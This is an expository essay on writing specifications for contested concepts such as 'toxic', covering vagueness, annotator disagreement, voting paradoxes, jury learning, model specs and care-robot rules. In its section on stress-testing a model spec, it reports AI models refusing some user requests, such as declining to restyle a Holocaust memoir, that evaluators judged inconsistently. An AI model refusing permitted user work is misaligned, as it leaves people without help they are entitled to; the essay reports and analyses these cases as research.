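For a team writing a specification, whether people would agree matters more than whether moral realism is true. Suppose there is a correct standard of toxicity, but people would dispute it even after ideal reflection. The team might adopt it by luck, but nobody could show Paul that it had. If everyone would accept some standard after ideal reflection, the team could hope to defend it to anyone with enough patience, whether or not an independent fact makes it correct. So proving that moral facts exist would do little to close the gap.

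### Hard choices

People may fail to settle a question because they lack information, because nobody has fixed the meaning of a word they are using, or because no common scale can rank the values involved. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) takes these explanations from the philosophy of vagueness and applies them to AI systems. It illustrates them with a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. The last column below applies each explanation to toxicity.

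| Source of the trouble | The heap | A specification of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (*epistemicism*) | An exact cutoff exists, and nobody knows it | A correct one exists, and the team should go on looking for it |
| Unsettled language (*semantic indeterminism*) | Persians and Romans may draw the line in different places, each correctly by their own usage | Each community can have a correct one, and a shared forum needs a new convention |
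| Incomparable values (*ontic incomparabilism*) | Someone who knew everything would still have no reason to prefer one cutoff to the next | No single one is correct, and evidence can't make the choice |

What engineers do depends on which explanation they accept. Dobbe and colleagues link the first to preference learning, in which a system starts out uncertain about what people want and infers it from their behaviour. This is sensible if there is one thing to infer. Otherwise, the system may treat the dispute between Ines and Paul as its own uncertainty and rate the compliment "60% toxic", which neither of them believes. Dobbe and colleagues link the second explanation to technical definitions and standards of fairness, and complain that these often defer the hard question to somebody else, as when a law calls for "harmonised standards" and leaves the details to providers. They link the third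 to refusal. People who think a system can't represent them fairly may reject it outright, although it is unclear what refusal alone would put in its place.

The heap is a slightly misleading model because people don't much care where a heap ends, but the three explanations also apply to disputes they do care about. A team can partly test these explanations. If a dispute disappears when people stop using the disputed word, it was about language. Ines and Paul still disagree without the word "toxic", which leaves ignorance and incomparable values. No test available today can distinguish those two, because the deciding evidence would be whether Ines and Paul still disagreed after ideal reflection.

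Two options may also be *on a par*, a relation the philosopher Ruth Chang defends, in which neither is better but they aren't equal. One can check for this by improving one option slightly. If Ines's rule and Paul's were exactly equally good, a trivial improvement to Paul's, such as one fewer complaint a year, would make it the better rule. If they are on a par, the improved version can be better than Paul's original and still not better than Ines's. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, takes up Chang's view that when the reasons are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing herself to one option.

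Chang was writing about one person with a difficult decision, such as which career to choose. Ines and Paul, however, each think their own rule is better, and neither finds the choice hard. The manager who has listened to both might find it hard. She can commit herself, as Chang suggests, but she would also be committing Ines, Paul and everybody else on the forum. Dobbe and colleagues accept this, and say that hard choices become political when many people are involved.

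### Aiming at a limit nobody can reach

Suppose fully informed people would all agree about toxicity. A team could then write a one-line requirement that a comment filter hide exactly the comments such people would hide. This has the form of a specification because it settles every case, but it is useless to an auditor, who can't find out whether it requires hiding any given disputed comment.

Yudkowsky saw that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's wishes doesn't make it one. For example, someone could replace a person with a potted plant and claim to read the person's wishes from its waving leaves. A more convincing substitute would be harder to detect. A language model asked what an ideally informed person would think of a comment may give a fluent and reasonable answer, but there are no ideally informed people to check it against.

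He answers the practical objection by proposing that the machine aim at the limit indirectly. CEV was meant as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure for finding out what solution people would want. That procedure could then replace itself with something better. Its programmers wouldn't have to answer every moral question correctly on the first try, although a badly chosen starting procedure could still do great harm. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail "visibly and safely". A system early in its development would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down.

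This moves the need for a specification to the starting procedure, which Yudkowsky says must be well defined in an engineering sense. Somebody has to decide whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them, and when they agree well enough to act on them. He admits that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, but he doesn't much mind as long as the result is a nice place to live. People who ended up with the other standard might care more about the difference. He adds that giving the decision to humanity is still a decision. Arbital recommends CEV only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced system with a complicated target, so the recommendation doesn't apply to people running a forum.

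In moderation, calling a programmer also favors one side, because the comment must be either visible or hidden while the question about the compliment is pending. If the filter leaves the comment up, Paul gets what he wanted, and if the filter hides it, Ines does.

A human team can still use a small part of the idea. Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Paul missed the word "not" in a comment, his colleagues can correct his label, because he would thank them for it. If he has heard Ines's whole argument and still disagrees, they may have good reasons to overrule him, but they can't claim to act on behalf of a wiser Paul.

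## Ways to choose a target while people disagree

A team that overrules Paul can do so by counting votes, deciding whose votes to count, letting each community keep its own standard, or writing a rule and enforcing it. Each method gives the filter a definite target without showing what "toxic" really means, and each can go wrong.

### What a majority label discards

If five annotators vote 5–0 that one comment is toxic and 3–2 that another is, majority voting labels both "toxic". The label doesn't record how many annotators disagreed, who they were or what reasons they had. Split votes are common. *Unfairness towards subjective opinions in Machine Learning* (Balayn, Szlávik and Bozzon, 2019) used a set of toxicity labels in which annotators disagreed about 61% of the comments. Annotators split evenly on one comment, which accused Israel of killing Arab children, so its label would depend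 on how a team breaks ties.

Majority labels often overrule the same people repeatedly, which is a greater hardship than losing an occasional vote. Balayn and colleagues grouped annotators by how often they departed from the majority and measured how well a simple classifier matched each group. A classifier trained on majority labels was right 68% of the time on average, but it did worst for the habitual dissenters, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the groups. When they trained it on individual labels and added each annotator's age, gender and education, average accuracy stayed at 68% and the standard deviation fell to 0.04. Treating dissenters better did not lower average accuracy here, but this was one simple model, and the result may not hold for others.

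Teams often call annotators who dissent "biased". Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that the word has two meanings. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but she need not be prejudiced. If she belongs to the group that a comment concerns, she may know more about it than the other annotators, and the average may reflect their prejudice. An average also doesn't account for the fact that a classifier's mistakes affect some people more than others.

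Majority voting has a good reputation partly because elections use it. Voters in an election know they are making a binding decision, and the people it binds can usually vote. Annotators, by contrast, are paid a small fee to report an opinion, and they rarely know what rule their answers will be used to set.

### The discursive dilemma

Even if the team wants to follow the majority, the majority's view may be inconsistent. Suppose the forum hides a comment if it is insulting and targets a group. A member complains about a rude driver and ends, "Typical Londoner, too important to say thank you." Ines thinks the comment is insulting and targets Londoners. Paul finds it insulting but thinks it is aimed at one driver. A third annotator, Mara, thinks it is about Londoners but takes it as mild teasing. A majority therefore thinks the comment is insulting and a majority thinks it targets a group,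 but only Ines thinks it meets both conditions for hiding it.

| | Insulting? | Targets a group? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes | yes |
| Paul | yes | no | no |
| Mara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each annotator's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Two of the three say the comment is insulting and two say it targets a group, but two also say it doesn't do both. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. If the team takes votes on the two conditions and then applies the rule, it hides the comment. If it takes votes on the final verdict, it leaves the comment up. Voting on the conditions lets the team tell the writer exactly which ones he met, while voting on the verdict respects the judgment of the two annotators who applied the whole rule and would have left the comment up. The team can't choose between these methods from the annotators'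 answers alone.

Adding annotators won't resolve the contradiction. Suppose 60% of people find a comment insulting, 60% think it targets a group, and the two opinions are unrelated. Then only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% think it does both, so a panel of 1,000 will almost always have a majority for each claim and a majority against the two combined. When the two shares are equal, this conflict arises whenever each is between 50% and about 71%, since 0.71 squared is roughly a half.

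The dilemma reverses if any one of several features is enough to break the rule. Three annotators may each see a different forbidden feature in a photograph. Each feature then loses by two votes to one, although all three people say that the photograph breaks the rule. (This can't be why Balagopalan and colleagues found more violations when they worked from the features, because it would have produced fewer.)

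### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The best-known result about combining opinions is Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, and people sometimes cite it as if it had shown that groups can't decide anything fairly. It concerns a group of at least two people who rank at least three options, each in any order they like. A rule has to turn their rankings into one ranking for the group, without going round in a circle. Arrow proved that no rule can always do this and also meet three conditions:

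- If everybody prefers *X* to *Y*, so does the group.
- The group's order of *X* and *Y* depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

The theorem doesn't apply when annotators choose only between "toxic" and "not toxic", because it requires more than two options. Majority voting then meets all three conditions, at least with an odd number of voters, so an argument against majority labels has to rest on what they discard.

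The theorem starts to matter when the forum adds a third option, such as showing the comment behind a warning. Suppose the annotators rank the options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | remove | warning | leave up |
| Mara | warning | leave up | remove |
| Paul | leave up | remove | warning |

Paul ranks the warning last because it shames the writer in public, while a removal is quiet. Two of the three prefer removal to a warning, two prefer a warning to leaving the comment up, and two prefer leaving it up to removal. So whichever option the team picks, a majority would have preferred a different one.

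Paul's unusual ranking causes the circle. If he always preferred the milder option, the warning would beat both alternatives, and the annotator in the middle would decide. So a team whose annotators disagree only about how severe to be can use the median. The theorem also doesn't cover numerical ratings, which carry more information than rankings, but a team that uses them has to assume that one annotator's 4 means the same as another's. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that every rule breaks some condition in some possible case, but some rules may still be better than others.

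### Where the moral choice goes

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, object to settling moral disagreements by vote, for a reason that doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. They distinguish *moral aggregation*, which weighs the considerations for and against an action, from *social aggregation*, which combines different people's verdicts. They argue that letting people vote when developers can't agree on how to weigh the considerations "merely relocates" the moral choice, because somebody still has to decide who gets a vote, how to measure what the voters think, and which rule combines the answers.

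The rule for combining competing values can change which options are allowed, even when the judgments on each value stay the same. For example, a platform might have to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it gets a plus for protecting children, a minus for suppressing history and no mark for public access. Keeping it gets a minus for protecting children and pluses for history and public access. If the platform allows any option with at least two pluses, it may only keep the photograph. If any minus is a veto, neither option is allowed, although the platform has to do one or the other.

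Votes pose the same problem. A developer who polls a million people has made at least three moral decisions before anyone answers, and the size of the poll makes those decisions easy to overlook. Baum and Slavkovik want developers to state the assumptions behind the vote and keep them open to revision, rather than stop polling people.

That seems right, and moving the choice can even help. Ines and Paul may find it easier to agree on who should judge a comment than on whether it is toxic, though if they find it harder, the team gains nothing.

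Counting people's views also gives them a reason to cheat. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) warns that people could manipulate a society's aggregate values to bias the AI systems built to follow them. (Slavkovik's co-author is Kevin Baum, a different person.) On a forum, fifty friends might be able to skew the result by signing up as annotators.

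### Keeping the distribution

A team can preserve minority judgments by training a model to predict how annotators will divide on a comment, for example 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". A moderator can then review the divided cases herself. She can't tell from the percentages who the 40% are, however, and a forum that hides every comment with a "toxic" share above 50% is still deciding by majority vote.

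A chatbot has more options, because it can describe several positions in one answer. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) think it often should when stakeholders disagree. They wrote 91 test prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement or missing information, and judged that only 13.7% of the answers from four models handled the difficulty properly. The prompts were artificial and the standard was their own, so the figure is only a rough indication. Describing several positions works only for some requests. If a user asks for a joke about Londoners, the chatbot has to tell it or refuse.

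Testing is also a problem. Fleisig and colleagues note that most researchers who model disagreement still score their models against majority labels. This scoring would penalize a model for correctly predicting a minority's view.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that the developer should choose whose judgments count and state that choice openly. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury of, say, twelve people, such as six women and six men, or four Black jurors. The jurors are annotators from the training data, and the model predicts how each of them would rate a new comment.

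The method resembles how a streaming service predicts whether a subscriber will like a film. A language model turns the comment into a list of numbers. The system also learns a list of numbers for each annotator and for each of her groups, such as her age band or political affiliation. Another network combines these lists to predict her rating, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The group numbers help because each person has rated only about 20 comments, and the individual numbers represent how she differs from her group. Unlike most films, a new comment has no earlier ratings, so the system has to rely on its text.

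To judge a comment, the system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages. In the moderation tests, a result of 1 or more counted as toxic. The developer can also see how many juries would have decided differently.

Gordon and colleagues trained the jury model on Kumar and colleagues' ratings. On comments that were not in the training data, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, against 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment. The ordinary classifier was much worse for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the jury model did about equally well for both (0.65 and 0.62). A version that used annotators' groups but did not distinguish individuals was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third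 of the improvement over the ordinary classifier, and learning about individual annotators accounted for the rest.

The researchers then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the answers. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original pool and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. These juries reversed the ordinary classifier's verdict on 13.6% of comments. Annotators had disagreed about the reversed comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest, so the choice of jury mattered more on contested comments.

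These results come from 2022, and newer models predict annotators better. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a successor that did at least as well as jury learning on every dataset tried and trained about twice as fast. Researchers still disagree about how much demographic information helps. One study found that using one attribute at a time didn't improve predictions, whereas *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports, from the same toxicity data, that combinations of attributes help substantially. Some newer methods predict for groups again. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) predicts a label from the comment, the annotator's group and the group that the comment is about. It therefore predicts the same opinion for everybody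 in a group, which Gordon and colleagues tried to avoid by modelling individuals.

A jury can include only people who have already labelled something. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites a finding that, for new annotators, models given information about the individual do no better than models that see only the text. If nobody from a village in Kenya labelled the training data, a developer can't add a villager to the jury by entering "Kenyan" as a juror's nationality. The jurors also never talk to each other, so a juror with a good argument can't persuade the rest. A real person who disagrees with the vote predicted for her has no chance to object.

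The size of the effect depends on small decisions about seats. Suppose the women available as jurors would rate a comment 1.4 on average and the men 0.7. A jury with *n* women out of twelve gives it

(1.4*n* + 0.7(12 − *n*)) / 12

With five women on the jury, the average is 0.99 and the comment stays up, but with six it is 1.05 and the filter hides it. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so that people can see how much the verdict depended on who was on the jury. A developer who had already decided what to hide could use the same tool to find a jury that supports that decision.

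The researchers admit that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They propose publishing the jury's composition so that people can contest it. They compare this to a *Batson challenge*, in which a party in an American court objects that the other side removed a juror on forbidden grounds, such as race. A majority label also depends on the makeup of its annotator pool, which was 74% white in the original data, but nobody chose that makeup on purpose, so there is nobody to challenge.

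### A separate standard for each community

A platform could let each community choose its own jury instead of choosing one for everybody. A support group for gay teenagers and a forum for stand-up comedians need different filters, and neither has much reason to care about the other's. Balayn and colleagues went further in 2019, suggesting that a model should label each comment separately for each reader. An adult could then read remarks that the filter hides from a child.

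One argument for letting people choose their own targets comes from political philosophy. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proposed that each person should have the final say on some matters. Baum and Slavkovik apply the idea to personal devices. Somebody who thinks nudity is wrong may want her phone to block it, and a national vote on what her phone should block would violate her autonomy.

Sen also proved that no rule can always respect both such rights and the preferences that everyone shares. Suppose Ines finds a joke demeaning. She would prefer that nobody saw it, but if one person must, she would rather see it herself, because Paul would repeat it. Paul most wants Ines to see it, because he thinks it would teach her that such jokes are harmless. His second choice is to see it himself, and his last is for nobody to see it. If each sets their own filter, Ines blocks the joke and Paul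 doesn't, so only Paul sees it. Yet both would have preferred that only Ines saw it.

The example is contrived, but people do have strong views about what others read. Kumar and colleagues found that people often want a comment they dislike removed for everyone. Some have good reason, because a personal filter protects the reader but not the person the comment is about. If a man posts a woman's home address with a threat, hiding the post from her doesn't make her safer.

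Separate standards also fail where one decision binds everybody, as with a hospital's last bed or a self-driving car's brakes. Leibo and colleagues, who expect moral disagreement to last, would have to manage conflict in these cases too. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that some people might still hold a veto over shared systems because of their role, as a doctor might over a triage tool. This may be a good idea, but the veto would still bind patients and their families to the doctor's standard.

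### Written policies and their readers

When one standard has to apply to everyone, the owner of the system can write it down. This is the prescriptive labelling that worked well on hateful tweets, applied on a much larger scale. Chatbot companies do this in *model specifications* or *constitutions*, which state what the company will count as objective or harmful. Such a document is enough to train and test a model if its readers understand it the same way.

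Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, tested whether they do. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but they tested the Model Spec of its competitor OpenAI, which they described as the only detailed public one. They began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in ordinary use, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising his board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve computing costs.

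Twelve models answered the requests, and a language model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. They counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high because it means at least two models' scores differ by 3 points or more.

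Next, three language models from different companies read the whole Spec and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Over 5,000 answers, they compared as follows:

| Evaluator | Share flagged as non-compliant or ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% |
| o3 | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% |

Pairs of evaluators agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, against about 52% expected by chance, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42.

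A difference in strictness explains only part of this. Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more answers than o3. If the only difference had been that Claude was stricter, the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of the answers, but they disagreed on about 32.5%. Of all the answers, o3 flagged about 10% that Claude passed, and Claude flagged about 22.5% that o3 passed. Zhang and colleagues also found that no evaluator was consistently the strict one, and after checking they concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the Spec, not from oversights.

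Their examples make this plausible. In one, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provides it. o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude flagged it because leaving out well-established theories sacrifices accuracy. In another, a user asks the model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declines. Gemini approved, citing a clause in the Spec that lets a model push back politely, as a conscientious employee would. Claude objected, citing another clause that allows users to transform their own material.

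The next version of the Spec could include a sentence about omissions, which would settle the curriculum question. But that sentence would need words such as "important" or "misleading", and readers could disagree about what they mean. The dictionary definition of a pedestrian failed because of the same regress. Here, though, readers' values also affect how they interpret "misleading", so the dispute the policy was meant to end can recur over the policy's wording.

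Some of the trouble came from clauses that conflict. For example, when a researcher asks for information that could be useful or dangerous, helping him may break a safety rule, and refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions. Zhang and colleagues call this a logical contradiction. That seems too strong, because whoever writes the rules can usually remove the conflict by saying which rule comes first, though choosing the order is another moral decision.

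The researchers are less convincing about vaccines. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which they say conflicts with the Spec's principle that models should be willing to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. Part of their argument is that the subject has become politically controversial. But whether vaccines do more harm than good is largely a question of evidence, and political controversy doesn't make a concept contested. The company may still want its model to write the essay, for example as a debating exercise, but it has to decide which questions are matters of opinion before it can apply a rule about opinions.

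The researchers built every request to force a conflict, so the percentages don't describe ordinary conversations. They also come from three language models of 2025, and lawyers or moderators might agree more or less often. The disagreement matters in practice because developers use language models as judges when they train other models. If a company trained on o3's verdicts instead of Claude's, 630 fewer of the 5,000 answers would count as failures under the same written policy. Although a written policy had replaced the majority label, the researchers still used a majority vote of the three evaluators to decide what the policy meant for most of their analysis. On the requests where the five OpenAI models disagreed most, that vote found all of them in breach 9.7% of the time. Counting an answer as a breach if even one evaluator objected raised the figure to 49.4%.

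### Who may decide

The owner of a small forum can set almost any policy because members who dislike it can leave. A defendant can't choose another court's software, and few patients can choose another transplant list. They are entitled to ask why someone else's conception of fairness or urgency should bind them, and the fact that a company wrote it down is a weak justification.

A better one is that a fair procedure produced the rule. People who lose a vote often obey the result while still thinking it mistaken, and Paul might do the same. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed aligning AI systems with principles produced by a fair process rather than with a fixed list of human values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. For example, Ines may think that the people a comment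 targets should have extra votes, while Paul may think that everyone should have just one.

The objection is sound, but it matters only if people disagree about procedures as much as they disagree about comments, and they may not. Somebody can be unsure what the ideal procedure is and still reject a secret rule or a judge who profits from the verdict. If Ines and Paul both accept a panel that members elect each year, the forum can decide about the compliment in a way that neither has to regard as an imposition, though their agreement doesn't make the panel right about toxicity. If they can't agree on any panel, the owner's decision has no more authority than before.

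Deciding whom to include is hard too. Bao and colleagues define *legitimate stakeholders* as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or duties of accountability are materially affected by the system's decision. On the forum, that covers the woman from Ohio, the man who wrote to her, the moderators and probably most readers. The definition is useful for checking whether anybody is missing, but it doesn't specify how much weight the owner should give each of them.

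Gordon and colleagues also worry that a company could avoid responsibility for a decision by saying that the jury made it. They answer that whoever deploys the classifier remains responsible for what it does. That has to be right, since the company picked the jurors and could have overruled them.

An appeal helps people whom the procedure has treated badly. It can correct a moderator who misread the policy, and repeated appeals about one clause show where the wording is unclear. But the people hearing the appeal need the power to change the rule if they are to help somebody who understands it and thinks it wrong. In 2016 Facebook removed posts of the "Napalm Girl" photograph under its rule on nudity, and restored them after protests that began in Norway. The moderators may well have applied the rule correctly, since the protesters objected to the rule itself.

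Some people are more likely to appeal than others. Someone whose comment disappears notices it and may be angry enough to write in, while someone who objects to a comment the filter left up may just stop visiting the forum. If the owner revises her policy only in response to appeals, she will hear more from people whose comments were removed, and the policy may drift towards Paul's standard though nobody has argued for it.

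## Writing safety requirements on a contested concept

Once a forum's owner has adopted a policy, someone has to build a filter and show that it enforces the policy. An engineer working on a brake or an airbag starts from a hazard, refines a safety goal into requirements she can test, and keeps every link traceable. She can do the same for a comment filter if each requirement is definite. "The filter removes toxic comments" is not definite, because Ines and Paul would test it against different labels.

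### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking that a system meets the stated requirement, and *validation* means checking that the requirement was the right one. The airbag that opened over a pothole would have passed verification but failed validation.

A requirement that contains a disputed word can still be verified if its owner stipulates a definition. If she decides that "toxic" means whatever version 3.2 of her policy forbids, the tester can count mistakes. Validation is harder because people who dispute the word may also disagree about whether the requirement is right. After the pothole, everyone could see that the airbag's requirement was wrong, including the people who wrote it. But if version 3.2 follows Ines's standard and the filter hides the compliment to the woman from Ohio, Paul will take this as proof that the policy is wrong, while Ines will think it is working.

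Part of validation is still factual. Perhaps the owner adopted the policy because members kept leaving after strangers insulted them. She can measure whether fewer leave under version 3.2, and if the number doesn't change, even Ines has a reason to reconsider the policy. Counting departures is like requiring a car to avoid obstacles instead of pedestrians, because both state the hazard in words that nobody disputes. But this only helps up to a point. If a member leaves because others politely corrected his facts, Ines may count that as harm and Paul may not.

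### Where the disputed word enters the process

In the AMLAS guidance of Hawkins and colleagues, system engineers first decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet, without assuming any particular technology. Machine learning engineers then translate these into measurable properties of the model and validate the translation by having experts review it or by simulating a system that obeys the new requirements.

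In the safety argument that Hawkins and colleagues propose for the learned component, engineers state as an assumption that the requirements they were given are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify it. This is sensible for a pedestrian detector. For a comment filter, the assumption would cover the whole dispute over what counts as "toxic", so an auditor who reads only the machine learning part of the safety case might never come across it.

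Translating the requirement into measurable properties raises the dispute again. Nobody can measure a model's safety directly, so engineers choose measures such as the number of true positives, and usually have to trade false positives against false negatives. Hawkins and colleagues point out that some mistakes matter more than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than reading it as 70. Drivers would agree on that ranking, but Ines and Paul disagree about whether hiding the compliment is worse than leaving it up.

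Validation by expert review would then depend on the expert. Ines would approve a requirement based on her standard, and Paul would reject it. A simulation would show them which comments the filter would hide, and they would disagree about whether those comments should be hidden.

Hawkins and colleagues also explain why this problem may not have come up before. Society often lets an accountable person, such as a driver or a doctor, interpret a loosely worded limit on risk. When a model takes over the task, somebody has to interpret the limit while designing the model. A human moderator told to remove toxic comments could judge the compliment when she saw it and answer for her decision. The filter's designers have to decide in advance, and the filter will treat every similar compliment the same way.

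### The filter, from hazard to evidence

Suppose the forum has two hazards on its list. Members may be driven away by abuse, and the filter may silence people who have done nothing wrong. A panel elected by the members has adopted a policy, and the engineer writes this requirement (the numbers are invented):

> The filter shall hide comments that breach Comment Policy 3.2, adopted by the members' panel on 2 March. Three trained annotators shall label the test comments under that policy and reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80. The filter shall miss at most 10% of breaches and hide at most 1% of permitted comments, overall and for each listed group. Writers and readers may appeal to the panel, which shall review the policy by 2 September.

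Nearly every part of it contains both a decision and something an engineer can check:

| Part | Decision on record | Engineering evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 3.2 | What counts as a breach, and the panel's reasons | Records that the labels and tests used this version |
| Members' panel | Who had authority to adopt the policy | None |
| Trained annotators | How much disagreement to tolerate | Training records and measured alpha |
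| 10% and 1% | How bad each kind of mistake is | Error rates, with their uncertainty |
| Limits for each group | Which groups to protect, and by which definition of fairness | Error rates for each group |
| Appeals | Who may appeal, and who decides | Number of appeals, delays and share upheld |
| Review date | How long the policy binds people | Whether the review took place |

Setting the error limits is a decision, though it can look like a measurement. Suppose members post 10,000 comments a week, of which 200 breach the policy. A filter that just meets both limits hides 180 breaches and misses 20. It also hides 98 of the 9,800 permitted comments, which make up more than a third of everything it hides. A tester can measure all of these figures, but the panel has to decide whether catching 180 breaches justifies hiding 98 permitted comments.

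The tester may also have too few comments to test for a small group of members. If the filter hides none of 299 permitted comments, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. But a filter with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 comments without a mistake only 22% of the time. If she can't get more comments, she must acknowledge that the evidence for that group is weak.

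Errors in the labels can make even a perfect filter fail the test. Suppose annotators apply the policy correctly to 99% of comments. In a random week, they correctly label 198 of the 200 breaches, but they also mark 98 of the 9,800 permitted comments as breaches. The perfect filter leaves those 98 comments up, so it seems to have missed 98 of 296 breaches, or 33%, which exceeds a limit of 10%. A senior annotator could recheck every comment on which the filter and the labels differ. The perfect filter would then pass, but the recheck would not catch comments that a real filter and the annotators both got wrong.

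When somebody appeals, the panel can use the record to tell whether the filter made a mistake or the person objects to the policy itself. An engineer can fix a mistake, but only the panel can change the policy. When the panel adopts version 3.3, the team has to redo the labels and tests for the changed clauses, because the old ones no longer count as evidence. This extra work gives the team a reason to resist changes, which is a good argument for setting a review date in advance.

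### Rules for a care robot

Robot designers have a similar problem with principles such as "dignity" and "autonomy". *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to turn such principles into *SLEEC rules*, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. A team identifies the relevant principles, connects them to things the robot can do, and writes simple rules. It then looks for concerns and conflicts and refines the rules to deal with them.

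A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless". For example, a robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. The "unless" condition, called a *defeater*, cancels or replaces the usual response. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall objectives. They can specify when a robot should call an ambulance, but not whether a frail man should have a robot looking after him.

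Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user doesn't assent. In that case, don't call within 4 minutes.

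The team needed a *proxy* for autonomy, something the robot can detect that stands in for the principle, and stipulated that the user's assent would serve. Engineers can verify that the robot obeys a refusal, but validation requires judging whether a confused person who has just fallen is exercising her autonomy when she refuses, and doctors and families could easily disagree about that.

Software can check such rules for problems that their writers missed. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must now call within two minutes, but it is also banned from calling for another three. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban from four minutes to one. Any ban shorter than two minutes would remove this conflict. Keeping the four-minute ban but letting a fire override the refusal would also work. These repairs all make the rules consistent,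 but they differ in how long the robot must respect the user's refusal, and the software can't determine which is best.

A second check found that the robot could never call for help if the user was unconscious, because an unconscious person can't assent. Calinescu and colleagues limited the ban on calling without assent to users who respond when the robot speaks to them, so the robot needs a way to detect a response. Presumably the team all agreed that the robot should call for help for an unconscious user, but they hadn't thought of this case when they wrote the rule. The checks are best at finding oversights like this.

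### What the stakeholders could settle

The largest test so far suggests that such oversights are common. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) had teams of two to five people write 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a hospital triage system and drones that look for diseased trees. The eight participants included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist. After each team had reviewed its rules by hand and agreed on them, software found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, and 38 gaps, where the rules allowed something the team had listed as undesirable.

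The teams repaired nearly all the problems in the same session, leaving only one that they judged too complex. They added a rule in 60% of the repairs, refined one in 23%, and deleted or merged rules in the rest. We would expect this if people had mostly forgotten something rather than disagreed. Some gaps did take real discussion, such as whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. The software can show that the rules allow this, but the team has to decide whether to forbid it. The participants co-authored the paper and worked in small groups, so the study shows little about how patients, or a hostile pressure group, would have received the results.

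Later tools make the problems easier to understand. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) removed most of the irrelevant detail from the software's reports, and all four people who tried the new version resolved problems faster than with the old one. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to explain conflicts to people without technical training. For a contested concept, it would be more useful to know whether two people repair the same conflict in the same way than how fast each of them repairs it.

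*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example of how requirements may conflict. While a system is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors, he changes his consent to allow only partial tracking. If the system continues, it violates his consent, but if it stops, it fails to monitor him. The software traces the conflicting rules back to the values and trade-offs that people stated earlier, so the engineers can see which ones to reconsider.

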